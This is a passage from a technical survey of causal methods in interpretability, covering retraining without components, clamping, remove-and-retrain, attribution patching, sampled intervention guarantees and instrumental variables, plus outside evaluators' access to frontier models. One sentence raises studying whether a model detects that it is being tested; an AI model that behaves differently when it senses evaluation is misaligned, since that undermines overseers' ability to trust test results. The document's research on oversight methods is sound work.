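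The result is weaker evidence that a model can learn them without induction heads. One measure of an induction head is how strongly it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the plain model, 12 of 128 attention heads scored above 80% on this measure at some point in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. But heads with lower scores remained in the HAPAX model, and a model that has learned to avoid repeats can still use heads that find them. Six of the ten strongest heads made the repeated token less likely, compared with two of ten in the plain model.

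Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that skipped tokens completing a pair similar to an earlier one, which left out 52.5% of the tokens. Copying accuracy was 89% below the plain model's, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks was also lower, at 10.9% on the standard test and 12.8% with the answer kept out. The tasks may need some of the mechanism behind copying, or the model may only have lost too much useful training. A control that masked a random 52.5% of tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

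The main results come from one training run per method. The same pattern appeared in two more pairs of runs, which used different hardware and numerical precision, and in a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. All these models are small by current standards and scored poorly on many of the tasks, so the results may not apply to harder kinds of in-context learning.

### Adding practice at copying

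Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether extra training on copying improves in-context learning, as it should if in-context learning depends on how strongly a model develops induction heads. They changed only the training data, mixing ordinary text with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other models got snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. At each of three sizes, from 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, all the models used the same amount of computation.

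The snippets did not reliably improve in-context learning. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the one trained only on natural text averaged 24.2% on 14 standard benchmarks, and the best one trained with snippets averaged 24.3%. The natural-text model did best on a second set of 19 short tasks.

Sabry and Belz say that the snippets reliably increased induction-head activity, but their measurements support this only for the smaller models. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had higher early peaks in its induction scores than the model trained on repeated snippets, and more heads with positive scores (12 against 6). The result at that size is therefore a poor test of whether stronger induction heads help.

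They also ablated the most induction-like heads in the finished models, in practice one per layer, and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the change in average score on the 19 short tasks, as a percentage of the intact model's score.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | Repeated snippets: induction heads | Repeated snippets: random heads |
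|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The natural-text models lost the most at every size, even though they had no special practice at copying. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets led the other models to form several redundant induction heads, so removing one per layer mattered less. The pattern fits this account, but the scores are noisy: removing random heads apparently improved one model by 17%. The snippets also displaced natural text, and the models trained with them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

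The study shows that a network's training data can affect how much it relies on a component. Therefore, an ablation result for one model may not hold for another with the same architecture.

### Clamping activations during training

A researcher can also give a network a working component and observe how the rest of the network learns. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did this with a two-layer transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Each input contained two labelled images, followed by a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label.

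Singh and colleagues studied a network whose second layer had eight attention heads, most of which became induction heads. In the finished network, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head did almost nothing. They then trained new networks with only one of the eight heads active from the start. The network reached near-perfect accuracy whichever head they left on, but it took longer, so the extra heads sped up learning but were not necessary.

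Next they asked why induction heads appear so suddenly. They used clamping, which sets chosen activations throughout training to the values that a finished mechanism would produce. A small example shows why this is informative. Let a network's output be the product *abc*, with a target of 1 and a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes *a* at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, and learning is very slow until all three have grown. With *b* and *c* clamped at 1, the rate starts at 0.9 and *a* approaches its target smoothly. Several parts that each learn smoothly can therefore produce a sudden jump when each is useless without the others.

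In the transformer, the jump normally lasted about 200,000 training steps. It lasted about 75,000 steps when Singh and colleagues clamped the first layer, which gives each token information about the one before it, and about 50,000 when they clamped the copying of the label. When they clamped everything except the copying, the loss fell smoothly, without a jump. They conclude that the first layer's information about the previous token, the matching of images and the copying of labels have to develop together.

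This also explained why some data delay the jump. More image classes slowed only the matching, and more labels slowed only the copying. Ablating the finished network could not have shown this, because by then all three parts are in place. However, the network is tiny, and the researchers had to know what a finished mechanism looks like before they could clamp it.

### When suppressing a component does harm

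Chen and colleagues studied a case where preventing a structure from forming did hurt performance. During training, BERT abruptly develops attention heads that attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, such as from a verb to its object. Its accuracy on BLiMP, the test of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, rises soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues added a penalty on this kind of attention and trained three models for each condition. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

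| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | Average score on language-understanding tasks (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attention to grammatical neighbours suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs this attention structure to develop grammatical abilities. But the loss and the GLUE score also got worse, so some of the harm may be general. A word's grammatical neighbours are often the most useful words for predicting it, and a model that can't attend to them may do worse at everything. Penalising attention to other, equally informative words would help show whether the harm is specific to grammar. The suppressed models still scored 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent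 some of what it needs.

Suppressing the structure briefly at the start of training did no harm, but after longer suppression it never appeared in its usual form, even once the penalty was removed. A network may therefore fail to learn an ability without a component because it missed a stage of training, not because the finished ability requires that component.

If the suppression is incomplete, even a clear change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) examines why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. Suppressing grammatical attention and copying reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The remaining decline could have another cause, or the suppression may have been incomplete.

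### Remove and retrain

Retraining can also test claims about which parts of the input matter. Many methods score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's decision. An obvious check is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether accuracy falls, but an image with holes in it is unlike anything the classifier has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called remove and retrain:

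1. Score every pixel in the training and test images.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered images, five times for each method and share.
4. Compare the drop in accuracy with the drop after removing random pixels.

An image classifier was right on 76.68% of intact images. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but new classifiers trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from missing information. Several popular methods for scoring pixel importance were no better than random choice at finding the pixels that retrained classifiers need.

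Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were meant to explain the original classifier's decisions, not those of the retrained one. If two regions carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy after retraining, even if the original classifier relied entirely on that region. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing increasing shares of the pixels, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. This detects redundancy in the images, but it can't show which copy the original classifier used.

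Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a method can also do well on the test without capturing anything about the classifier. They blurred the importance scores. Blurring cannot add information about the network that produced the scores, yet one kind improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. Removing the pixels with the highest blurred scores takes out solid patches, which are harder to fill in from the surrounding pixels than scattered pixels are. Classifiers retrained on photographs of birds were right 71.0% of the time after half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28.2% of the time after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed.

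They also give a proof with two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, where the label equals the first pixel. Suppose the network relies on the first pixel for half the images and the second for the rest, and the scores correctly mark the pixel it relied on. After the marked pixel is removed, a retrained classifier can still be right 75% of the time. If the scores instead always mark the first pixel, accuracy falls to 50%. The comparison would rank these scores higher, although they carry no information about the network.

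### From the retrained network back to the original

If a network can learn an ability without a component, the ability doesn't require that component, but the original network may still have used it. This probably happened in the HAPAX experiments. Şahin and colleagues ablated the heads that carry information from each token to the next, which induction heads need. Removing the two strongest brought the plain model's accuracy on in-context tasks close to zero, but did less damage to the HAPAX model. The plain model therefore relied on part of the induction mechanism more heavily than a model with similar abilities had to. These heads have other functions too, such as joining the pieces of a long word, so the result doesn't prove that the plain model used its induction heads for these tasks.

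Retraining a network without a component also changes other parts of the network. Two networks can differ simply because they started from different random weights. For example, only one of Quirke's three small arithmetic networks developed a compact state for the operation. Researchers therefore need to compare several networks trained without the component with several trained normally, and check how each group performs the task.

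Retraining is best suited to claims about development, such as the claim that a network must form induction heads before it can learn from examples in its prompt. It can't settle whether a particular component represents grammatical number. Even if another network learns agreement without such a component, the original network may still rely on its own every time it chooses between "is" and "are".

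## When ablation, patching and retraining cannot be done

Şahin and colleagues could train a model with 1 billion parameters twice to test a claim about induction heads. Nobody is likely to train a leading commercial model twice for such a test, and most researchers can't read such a model's activations. Four kinds of obstacle can rule out a test, and each leaves different options open.

| Obstacle | Example | What remains possible |
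|---|---|---|
| Access | A company lets outsiders exchange only text with its model | Varying the prompt, or testing an open model instead |
| Cost | Retraining would take millions of processor hours | Estimating effects from gradients, or retraining a smaller model |
| Number | A few hundred components have more combinations than anyone could test | Testing a random sample |
| Definition | Nobody knows where the concept is, or how to vary it alone | Patching larger parts, or averaging over many imperfect contrasts |

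### Models that outsiders can only prompt

Companies usually offer their strongest models through an interface that takes text and returns text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely next tokens. If these are the model's unmodified probabilities, an outsider can calculate the outcome measure used in patching experiments, because ln p(are) − ln p(is) equals the logit difference. But the outsider cannot set one component's output, since a new prompt changes all the components at once.

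Even professional evaluators often work without these methods. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed the company's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It also ran its own tests for 10 business days through the ordinary interface, with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026).

Some evaluators gained more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team can use internal tools and has access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The team can run a patching experiment only if those tools can change activations, which is unclear from the phrase "employee-like".

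In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors may receive model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training data, depending on the assessment. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will "analyze model internals", mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. METR's access includes sampling from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and their raw written reasoning, which it says is not comparable to employee-level access.

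Of these four roles, only Goodfire's clearly involves a model's internals. Access to earlier checkpoints is still an improvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final one. Sampling text from earlier checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared, but not which component produces it.

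### What a sweep and a retraining run cost

Researchers who have a model's weights may still lack the computing power for these tests. A hypothetical model might have 100 billion parameters and 100 layers, each with 100 attention heads and 40,000 MLP neurons, and be trained on 10 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six.

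Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, each 20 tokens long, and patches each of a model's 10,000 heads at every position, one at a time. That takes 10,000 × 20 × 1,000 = 200 million forward passes. The table compares this with larger experiments, assuming a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Experiment | Operations | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
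| Patch every head | 8 × 10²⁰ | 560 |
| Patch every neuron | 3.2 × 10²³ | 220,000 |
| Patch every pair of heads | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million |
| Retrain the model once | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 million |

At $2 an hour, patching every head costs about $1,100, and reusing the outputs of the layers before the patch roughly halves that. Retraining once costs about $8.3 million, so three runs with the component and three without it would cost about $50 million. Patching single heads is therefore affordable even in a large model, but retraining is realistic only for small models, whose results may not carry over to larger ones.

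### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the single patches at once. Let F(h) be the metric on the corrupted prompt, such as the logit difference, when a component has the activation *h*. The method replaces the true effect of a patch with a straight-line approximation:

F(h_clean) − F(h_corr) ≈ (h_clean − h_corr) · ∇F(h_corr)

The gradient ∇F gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, computes this gradient for every component at every position. Each pair of prompts needs one clean forward pass, one corrupted forward pass and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so each pair in the example above needs the equivalent of about four forward passes instead of 200,000.

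The approximation is good if the metric changes at a nearly constant rate between the two activations, and it can be very poor otherwise. An attention head that chooses between two tokens gives one of them the weight

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where *s* is the difference between the tokens' scores. If *s* is −6 on the corrupted prompt and 6 on the clean one, patching raises the weight by 0.995. But the curve is almost flat at −6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the estimated rise is only 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03. The method would dismiss a component that controls nearly all of the head's attention. If *s* starts at 0 instead, the true rise is 0.498 and the estimate is 1.5.

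Small errors also matter when two large effects nearly cancel, as they do under self-repair. Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to a logit and later components subtract 0.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the approximation overstates the later response by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01.

Adding up the estimates for single components also misses the interactions between them, just as adding up the effects of real single patches does.

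Researchers therefore use attribution patching mainly to choose components for real patches. Those patches reveal false alarms but miss components that the estimate wrongly ranks near zero, so it is worth also patching a random sample of the components ranked near zero. János Kramár and colleagues (2024) developed AtP*, a version that recalculates attention weights instead of approximating them, which deals with the flat-curve problem in attention. Outsiders cannot use either version on a closed model, because calculating a gradient requires the weights.

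### Guarantees from a sample of interventions

Cheaper patches don't make it possible to test every combination of components. An alternative is to choose interventions at random and estimate their average result, much as a pollster estimates the views of a country from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to do this. The researcher states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, with what probabilities, and a score *Y* between 0 and 1 for each test. The quantity of interest is the average score θ over all of them. After *n* random tests, with a chance of at least 1 − δ, the sample average is within

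√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests, however many interventions exist. Scanning many components costs more, because some will look good by luck. Dividing δ by the number of components corrects for this. With 10,000 heads, the requirement rises to about 2,580 tests for each head.

That formula assumes the researcher fixed *n* in advance. In practice, people look at results as they come in and stop when these seem convincing, which gives chance many opportunities to mislead them. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, ranges that have a 95% chance of containing θ at every moment, however long testing goes on. One construction gives the *n*th look an error allowance of

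δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These allowances add up to δ over infinitely many looks. They also widen the range, so a margin of 0.05 now takes about 4,200 tests.

A second construction usually gives a much narrower range. For each possible value *m* of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below *m*. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out every *m* for which the gambler has reached $20. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches $20 quickly if *m* is wrong.

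Asiaee tried both constructions on a network that recognises handwritten digits and a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced the values of a random selection of these units with their values from another image, in both networks, and checked whether the networks still agreed. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible selections, too many to test them all. When each unit had a 10% chance of selection, the networks agreed 99.0% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish agreement of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. When the chance of selection was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. The guarantee covers only the interventions the researcher chose to sample from, and choosing interventions that replace fewer units can make the same simplification look almost perfect.

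In GPT-2's names task, 102 tests were enough to show that a circuit of 13 heads restored at least 90% of the clean behaviour on average. Testing three name mover heads alone took 110 tests.

Researchers can also test suspicious interventions more often if they weight each result by the intervention's probability under the original plan divided by its probability under the new one. In the digit network, concentrating on units with large outgoing weights raised the number of tests from 64 to 131. Asiaee found this targeting more useful for detecting failures than for confirming that an explanation is good.

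Averages can hide rare failures. If one intervention in 10,000 breaks an explanation, 738 random tests have a 93% chance of missing it. Asiaee also says that the method reliably measures a chosen score but can't show that the score captures the causal structure of interest. A patch that works through a dormant pathway would pass as easily as one that works through the pathway the network normally uses.

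### Concepts with no known place or no clean contrast

More computing power doesn't help if nobody knows what to intervene on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that networks don't divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers with one function each, and that researchers have found neurons and heads that respond to several kinds of feature. A network also may not use the concept researchers expect. People might do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) with carries, but one small transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which describe numbers as waves. Researchers who searched that network for a carry could fail to find one and still not know what to look for instead.

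When researchers don't know where a network carries some information, they can patch whole layers and then progressively smaller parts. A successful patch of a whole layer shows that the information passes through that layer, but gives little evidence about the form the information takes there.

Other concepts are hard to vary on their own. "Keys" and "key" differ in little besides number, but changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Spain" changes the country as well as the truth of the sentence. The researcher can balance the test so that each country appears equally often in true and false statements, and average over many pairs, but this controls only for the differences the researcher thought of. It is harder still to study whether a model detects that it is being tested, because any prompt that makes detection more likely must also differ in some other way.

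Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have a degree of access to artificial networks that is impossible in biological systems. Stimulating a brain usually affects many cells at once, so a neuroscientist can rarely change one cell without affecting others.

### Testing an open model instead

A researcher who can't experiment on a closed model can experiment on one with public weights and assume that the closed model works similarly. This assumption is reasonable for features that follow from a shared design, such as how attention heads move information between tokens. It is much weaker for claims about what a given component represents, because experiments by Quirke and by Sabry and Belz showed that a different random starting point or different training data can change what a network develops and relies on.

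Finding the same mechanism in several open models is only limited evidence that a closed model has it too. If all five models tested have the mechanism, the true share of models with it could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence, even if the five were a random sample of all models. The closed model is also not a random draw, since it may be larger and have different training data.

The best use of an open model is to derive a prediction that can be tested on a closed model using only text. If a model answers by copying from the examples in its prompt, it should do badly when none of the examples contains the answer, as the plain model in the HAPAX experiments did at judging sentiment. If a closed model failed similarly, that would suggest it copies too, but wouldn't show which components do the copying.

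### Why recordings are not enough

Sometimes a researcher can read activations but not change them, for example when a company has released only recordings of them. The input is then still a confounder. The usual remedy is to compare cases in which the confounder has the same value, but in a network without randomness, the component has the same activation *h*(*x*) on every run with input *x*. The researcher therefore cannot learn from the data what would happen on *x* if the activation were different.

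Holding only some features of the input constant leaves more variation, but all of it still comes from the input, possibly from a feature that affects the verb by another route.

To replace an intervention, researchers need variation in the component that does not come from the confounders. For the suspected number component, something would have to shift its activation towards "plural" in some runs and "singular" in others, without any systematic change in the other features that influence the choice between "is" and "are".

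## Instrumental variables: using variation that reaches the output only through the component

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a source of variation that shifts a suspected cause, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Economists use instruments when they can't run an experiment. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) describes David Card's well-known study of education and earnings. People with more education earn more, but ability and family background affect both. Card used living near a college as the instrument, because it makes further study more likely and presumably doesn't raise earnings in any other way. If people who live near a college earn more, education is the likely reason.

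In a neural network, the suspected cause is a component's activation *A*, and the outcome *Y* might be the logit difference between "are" and "is". The instrument *Z* must shift *A* at random.

### Three conditions and an estimator

An instrument has to meet three conditions:

- Relevance: *Z* changes *A*.
- Independence: *Z* is unrelated to the confounders, *U*.
- Exclusion: *Z* affects *Y* only through *A*.

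Suppose the effect is also linear, so that Y = βA plus whatever the confounders contribute. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they vary together. By independence and exclusion, *Z* has zero covariance with the confounders' contribution, so cov(Z, Y) = β · cov(Z, A), and therefore

β = cov(Z, Y) / cov(Z, A)

The numerator of this fraction is how much the outcome varies with the instrument, and the denominator is how much the component's activation varies with it. If the instrument takes only two values, the estimate is the difference in average outcome between the two values divided by the difference in average activation. This is called the Wald estimator.

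Researchers often calculate the estimate with two-stage least squares. They first predict *A* from *Z*, then predict *Y* from the predicted values of *A*. The predicted values contain only the variation that came from the instrument, so the confounders can't distort the second step.

For example, let *Z* and *U* be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let

A = Z + U and Y = A + 2U

The true effect of *A* on *Y* is 1. An ordinary regression of *Y* on *A* gives cov(A, Y)/var(A) = 4/2 = 2, because the estimate includes some of the confounder's effect. The instrumental variable estimate is cov(Z, Y)/cov(Z, A) = 1/1 = 1, which matches the true effect. But if *Z* also adds 0.5Z directly to *Y*, exclusion fails and the estimate rises to 1.5.

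The same violation biases the estimate far more when the instrument is weak. The table shows the example again with A = 0.1Z + U, so that *Z* barely changes the component.

| Case | Regression | Instrument | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong instrument, all conditions met | 2.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Strong instrument, *Z* also adds 0.5Z to *Y* | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weak instrument, all conditions met | 2.98 | 1.0 | 1 |
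| Weak instrument, *Z* also adds 0.5Z to *Y* | 3.03 | 6.0 | 1 |

In the last row, the instrumental-variable estimate is less accurate than the regression estimate it was meant to correct, because the estimator divides the direct effect of 0.5 by 0.1.

Researchers can check an instrument's relevance with data, but they have to use what they know about the system to argue for independence and exclusion, because data can't establish either (*IV Co-Scientist*, 2026). Lin and Liu borrow their call for stated assumptions from economics, but say explicitly that they are not proposing the use of instruments.

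### A neuron's role as a mediation question

Neuroscientists can rarely control one cell at a time, so they have developed instrumental variable methods further than researchers who study artificial networks. Jones and Kording (2019) argue in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* that when neuroscientists say a neuron encodes a stimulus, they usually mean that it helps carry the stimulus's influence to behaviour. Recordings alone seldom support such a claim about mediation.

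If a stimulus *s* affected behaviour *b* only through the recorded activity *r*, the stimulus could serve as the instrument, and the effect of the activity on behaviour would be cov(s, b)/cov(s, r). But experimenters typically record a tiny share of the neurons. The stimulus also affects behaviour through the rest, so cov(s, b) includes effects that don't pass through *r*. Jones and Kording say the estimate can then be arbitrarily wrong.

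They list four kinds of evidence that together make mediation more believable: the activity correlates with the stimulus and the behaviour, silencing the neurons abolishes the behaviour, activating them produces it, and the same activity doesn't appear in parallel pathways. For an artificial network, probing, ablation and patching provide rough equivalents of the first three. The fourth corresponds to the exclusion condition.

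### The refractory period as an instrument

Optogenetics makes neurons sensitive to light, so a laser pulse can make them fire. A typical pulse reaches many cells at once. If a downstream neuron then fires, any of the stimulated cells may have caused it, so the pulse is not a valid instrument for any single cell.

Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, found a candidate instrument specific to each neuron, its refractory period. For a few milliseconds after firing, a neuron can't fire again however strong the pulse. The exact moment when a neuron last fired is hard to predict, so whether it is refractory when a pulse arrives is close to random. Researchers can therefore compare pulses that arrived when the neuron was ready to fire with pulses that arrived when it was refractory.

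Suppose neuron B fires after 80% of the pulses that arrive when it is ready and none of those that arrive when it is refractory, and neuron C fires after 30% of the first group and 14% of the second. The estimated effect of a spike in B on C is (0.30 − 0.14)/0.80, or 0.2. If C fires equally often in both cases, the estimate is zero.

Lepperød and colleagues first simulated three neurons. The light stimulated A and B, but only B was connected to C. A wrongly appeared to drive C under both ordinary regression and a standard correlation method. The instrumental variable estimate was correct for B but slightly negative for A. The remaining error came from slow changes in background activity, which affect both the refractory state and C. They corrected for this by subtracting C's activity just before the response window, a technique called difference in differences, which brought the estimate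 for A close to zero.

In 480 larger simulated networks, the corrected instrument had significantly smaller errors on excitatory connections than any other method tested. For inhibitory connections, regression with the same before-and-after correction did better than the instrument. Lepperød and colleagues suggest that inhibition is harder to detect because it has a visible effect only when the downstream neuron was about to fire.

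The method needs about a million pulses for its estimates to converge, or about 14 hours of stimulation at the simulations' average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds. Errors grew as the light reached a larger share of the neurons. All the results come from simulations, because Lepperød and colleagues knew of no suitable recordings with known connections.

The exclusion assumption may also fail. A neuron is refractory because it has just fired, and that earlier spike may still be affecting C during the response window. For a real excitatory connection, this would make C fire more often in the comparison group and so shrink the estimate. The three-neuron test gave good results despite this, but the method might work less well for connections with slower effects.

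### The fly effectome

Stimulation is a better instrument when the experimenter can choose which neurons it acts on. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes driving chosen neurons in a fruit fly with lasers whose power varies at random. The experimenter sets the power, so it is independent of the fly's brain activity, and it can act only through cells that respond to light. The goal is to map the "effectome", which is how strongly each neuron affects every other neuron. The fly's existing wiring map, the connectome, shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they influence each other in a living animal.

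For one laser *L* and one stimulated neuron *X*, the effect on a downstream neuron *Y* is

cov(Y at the next moment, L now) / cov(X now, L now)

To separate the effects of several stimulated neurons, the experimenter needs at least as many independent lasers.

In one simulation, *X* and *Y* had no connection but shared a slowly drifting input. Regression showed a connection, and more data didn't remove the error. The instrumental variable estimate approached zero, the correct value.

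Pospisil and colleagues then simulated the whole brain, with 121,327 neurons, while stimulating one of them. The estimates were right on average but very noisy. Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs in a fly are connected, roughly a dozen partners per neuron, so nearly all the estimates were small random errors around a true value of zero. To reduce this noise, the researchers used the connectome as a Bayesian prior, a starting assumption that data can overturn. The method assumes an effect very close to zero where the connectome has no connection, and otherwise starts from a value proportional to the number of synapses, which the data can change more easily.

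This cut the error by at least a factor of ten. With the largest amount of simulated data, the method explained the vast majority of the variation in the true strengths, while the plain instrument still explained none. The comparison is biased towards the prior, because Pospisil and colleagues generated the true strengths by randomly altering the connectome. They also showed that, with enough data, the method still reaches the right answer from a completely wrong prior, but more slowly.

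They chose favourable settings by hand, including laser power ten times the noise, and say that the estimates would converge slowly with a weak laser or slow brain activity. A real experiment would have to select a few neurons, record their voltages, stimulate each independently and match them to the connectome. The technology for each step exists, but nobody had combined them all in a fly. The experiments could be small, because on average about 50 neurons account for most of each of the ten activity patterns predicted to have the largest effects on the brain.

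Real neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one on another depends on what the rest of the brain is doing. In a more realistic simulation, the method recovered the effect of a small change in one neuron's activity, given the brain's current state. For an artificial network with public weights, the wiring is known, and a backward pass, as used in attribution patching, computes this effect exactly. Instruments are therefore most useful in networks that researchers can't fully control.

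### Why the input is a poor instrument

Researchers can always vary the input, and they can choose the variation at random. But the input fails the exclusion condition for the same reason that the stimulus does in the brain. The digit-adding network from the beginning of this account makes the failure exact. Its neuron h₁ holds *i* + *j* and has no effect on the output, which is *i* + *j* + *k*. If a researcher uses the digit *i* as an instrument for h₁, then

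cov(i, y) / cov(i, h₁) = var(i) / var(i) = 1

The true effect is 0. The digit reaches the output through h₂, and the estimator gives h₁ the credit.

Exclusion does hold if the component includes everything the input has to pass through, such as the entire residual stream after some layer, at every token. But then the estimate measures the effect of the whole layer and can't isolate any part of it that carries grammatical number.

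Another option is to keep the input's variation and adjust for measurable confounders. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) did this for toxic language. Toxic language is more common in some topics than in others, so a part of the network that merely tracks the topic could appear responsible for toxicity. The researchers sorted prompts into three topics and weighted them so that topic no longer predicted which prompt the model received. In two language models, responsibility for toxicity then appeared more evenly spread over the MLP layers.

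This removes only the confounding that three broad topics capture. The method also assumes that any prompt could have occurred with any activation, which is false in a network where the prompt determines the activation. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reduce it by compressing prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each. They had not yet checked the result by ablating the layers.

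### Candidate instruments inside a network

A network has no randomness once its input is fixed, so an instrument has to come from randomness that someone adds. The table compares three sources of such randomness against a random change of input.

| Source of variation | Relevance | Independence | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random change of input | Usually holds | Holds | Fails, because the input has other routes to the output |
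| Random noise added to the component | Holds if the noise is large enough | Holds | Holds if the noise enters nowhere else |
| Dropout | Can fail if the component's average activation is near zero | Holds | Holds if the component has its own random switch |
| Noise in routing | Holds only for tokens that were nearly a tie | Holds for the noise, but not for the choice of route | Usually fails, because another part takes over |

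Asiaee calls adding noise a soft intervention, meaning one that changes how a component computes its value without fixing that value. The component becomes h(x) + Z, where *Z* is a fresh random number on each run. The noise meets all three conditions by design. Anyone who can add noise to a component can usually patch it too, so noise is mainly a convenience. It lets a researcher estimate the effects of many components from the same runs by adding independent noise to each, although each component's noise makes the other estimates less precise.

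Artificial networks also have an advantage over brains, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice, with and without the noise, and subtract one run from the other. In the worked example, this cancels *U* completely, so a single pair of runs gives the right answer, whereas a neuroscientist might need a million pulses.

Dropout switches units off independently of the input, so it could be an instrument for a unit if the developers recorded which units were dropped. But suppose a grammatical-number component has the value −1 for singular nouns and +1 for plural ones, and the prompts contain equal numbers of each. Dropping the component sets its value to 0, which raises it for singular nouns and lowers it for plural ones, so the average doesn't change and the estimator's denominator is zero. Analysing singular and plural nouns separately solves this. Dropout is also normally switched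 off after training, and some models never use it.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The choice depends on the token, so it is confounded, but some developers add random noise to it during training. The noise changes the choice only when two experts were nearly tied for a token, and such tokens may be unusual. A token that no longer goes to expert 1 goes to expert 2 instead, so an estimate that uses the noise as an instrument measures the difference between the two experts, not the contribution of either.

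People who can only prompt a model have one further source of randomness, the sampling of each word from the model's probabilities. This doesn't help much, because a sampled word becomes part of the input for the next step and can affect later words through every component.

### Using an imprecise intervention

An intervention that only partly works can still serve as an instrument for the state it shifts. In an example from Lepperød and colleagues, stimulation raises a biological neuron's chance of firing only from 20% to 30%. Comparing outcomes in trials with and without stimulation therefore understates the effect of a spike by a factor of ten. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the 0.1 change in firing probability corrects this.

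Suppose a researcher adds a vector to a layer to change a component's value from singular to plural, but the value moves only 40% of the way. If the logit difference between "are" and "is" rises by 1.2, the implied effect of a full change is 1.2/0.4, or 3. This estimate assumes that the vector affects the logit difference only through the component, which is doubtful if the vector also reflects word frequency or a final *s*.

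A second imprecise intervention can help check this. If it moves the component 20% of the way and raises the logit difference by 1.0, the implied effect is 5. This disagrees with the first estimate, so either at least one intervention breaks a condition or the effect isn't linear. Agreement would be reassuring only if the interventions were unlikely to share side effects.

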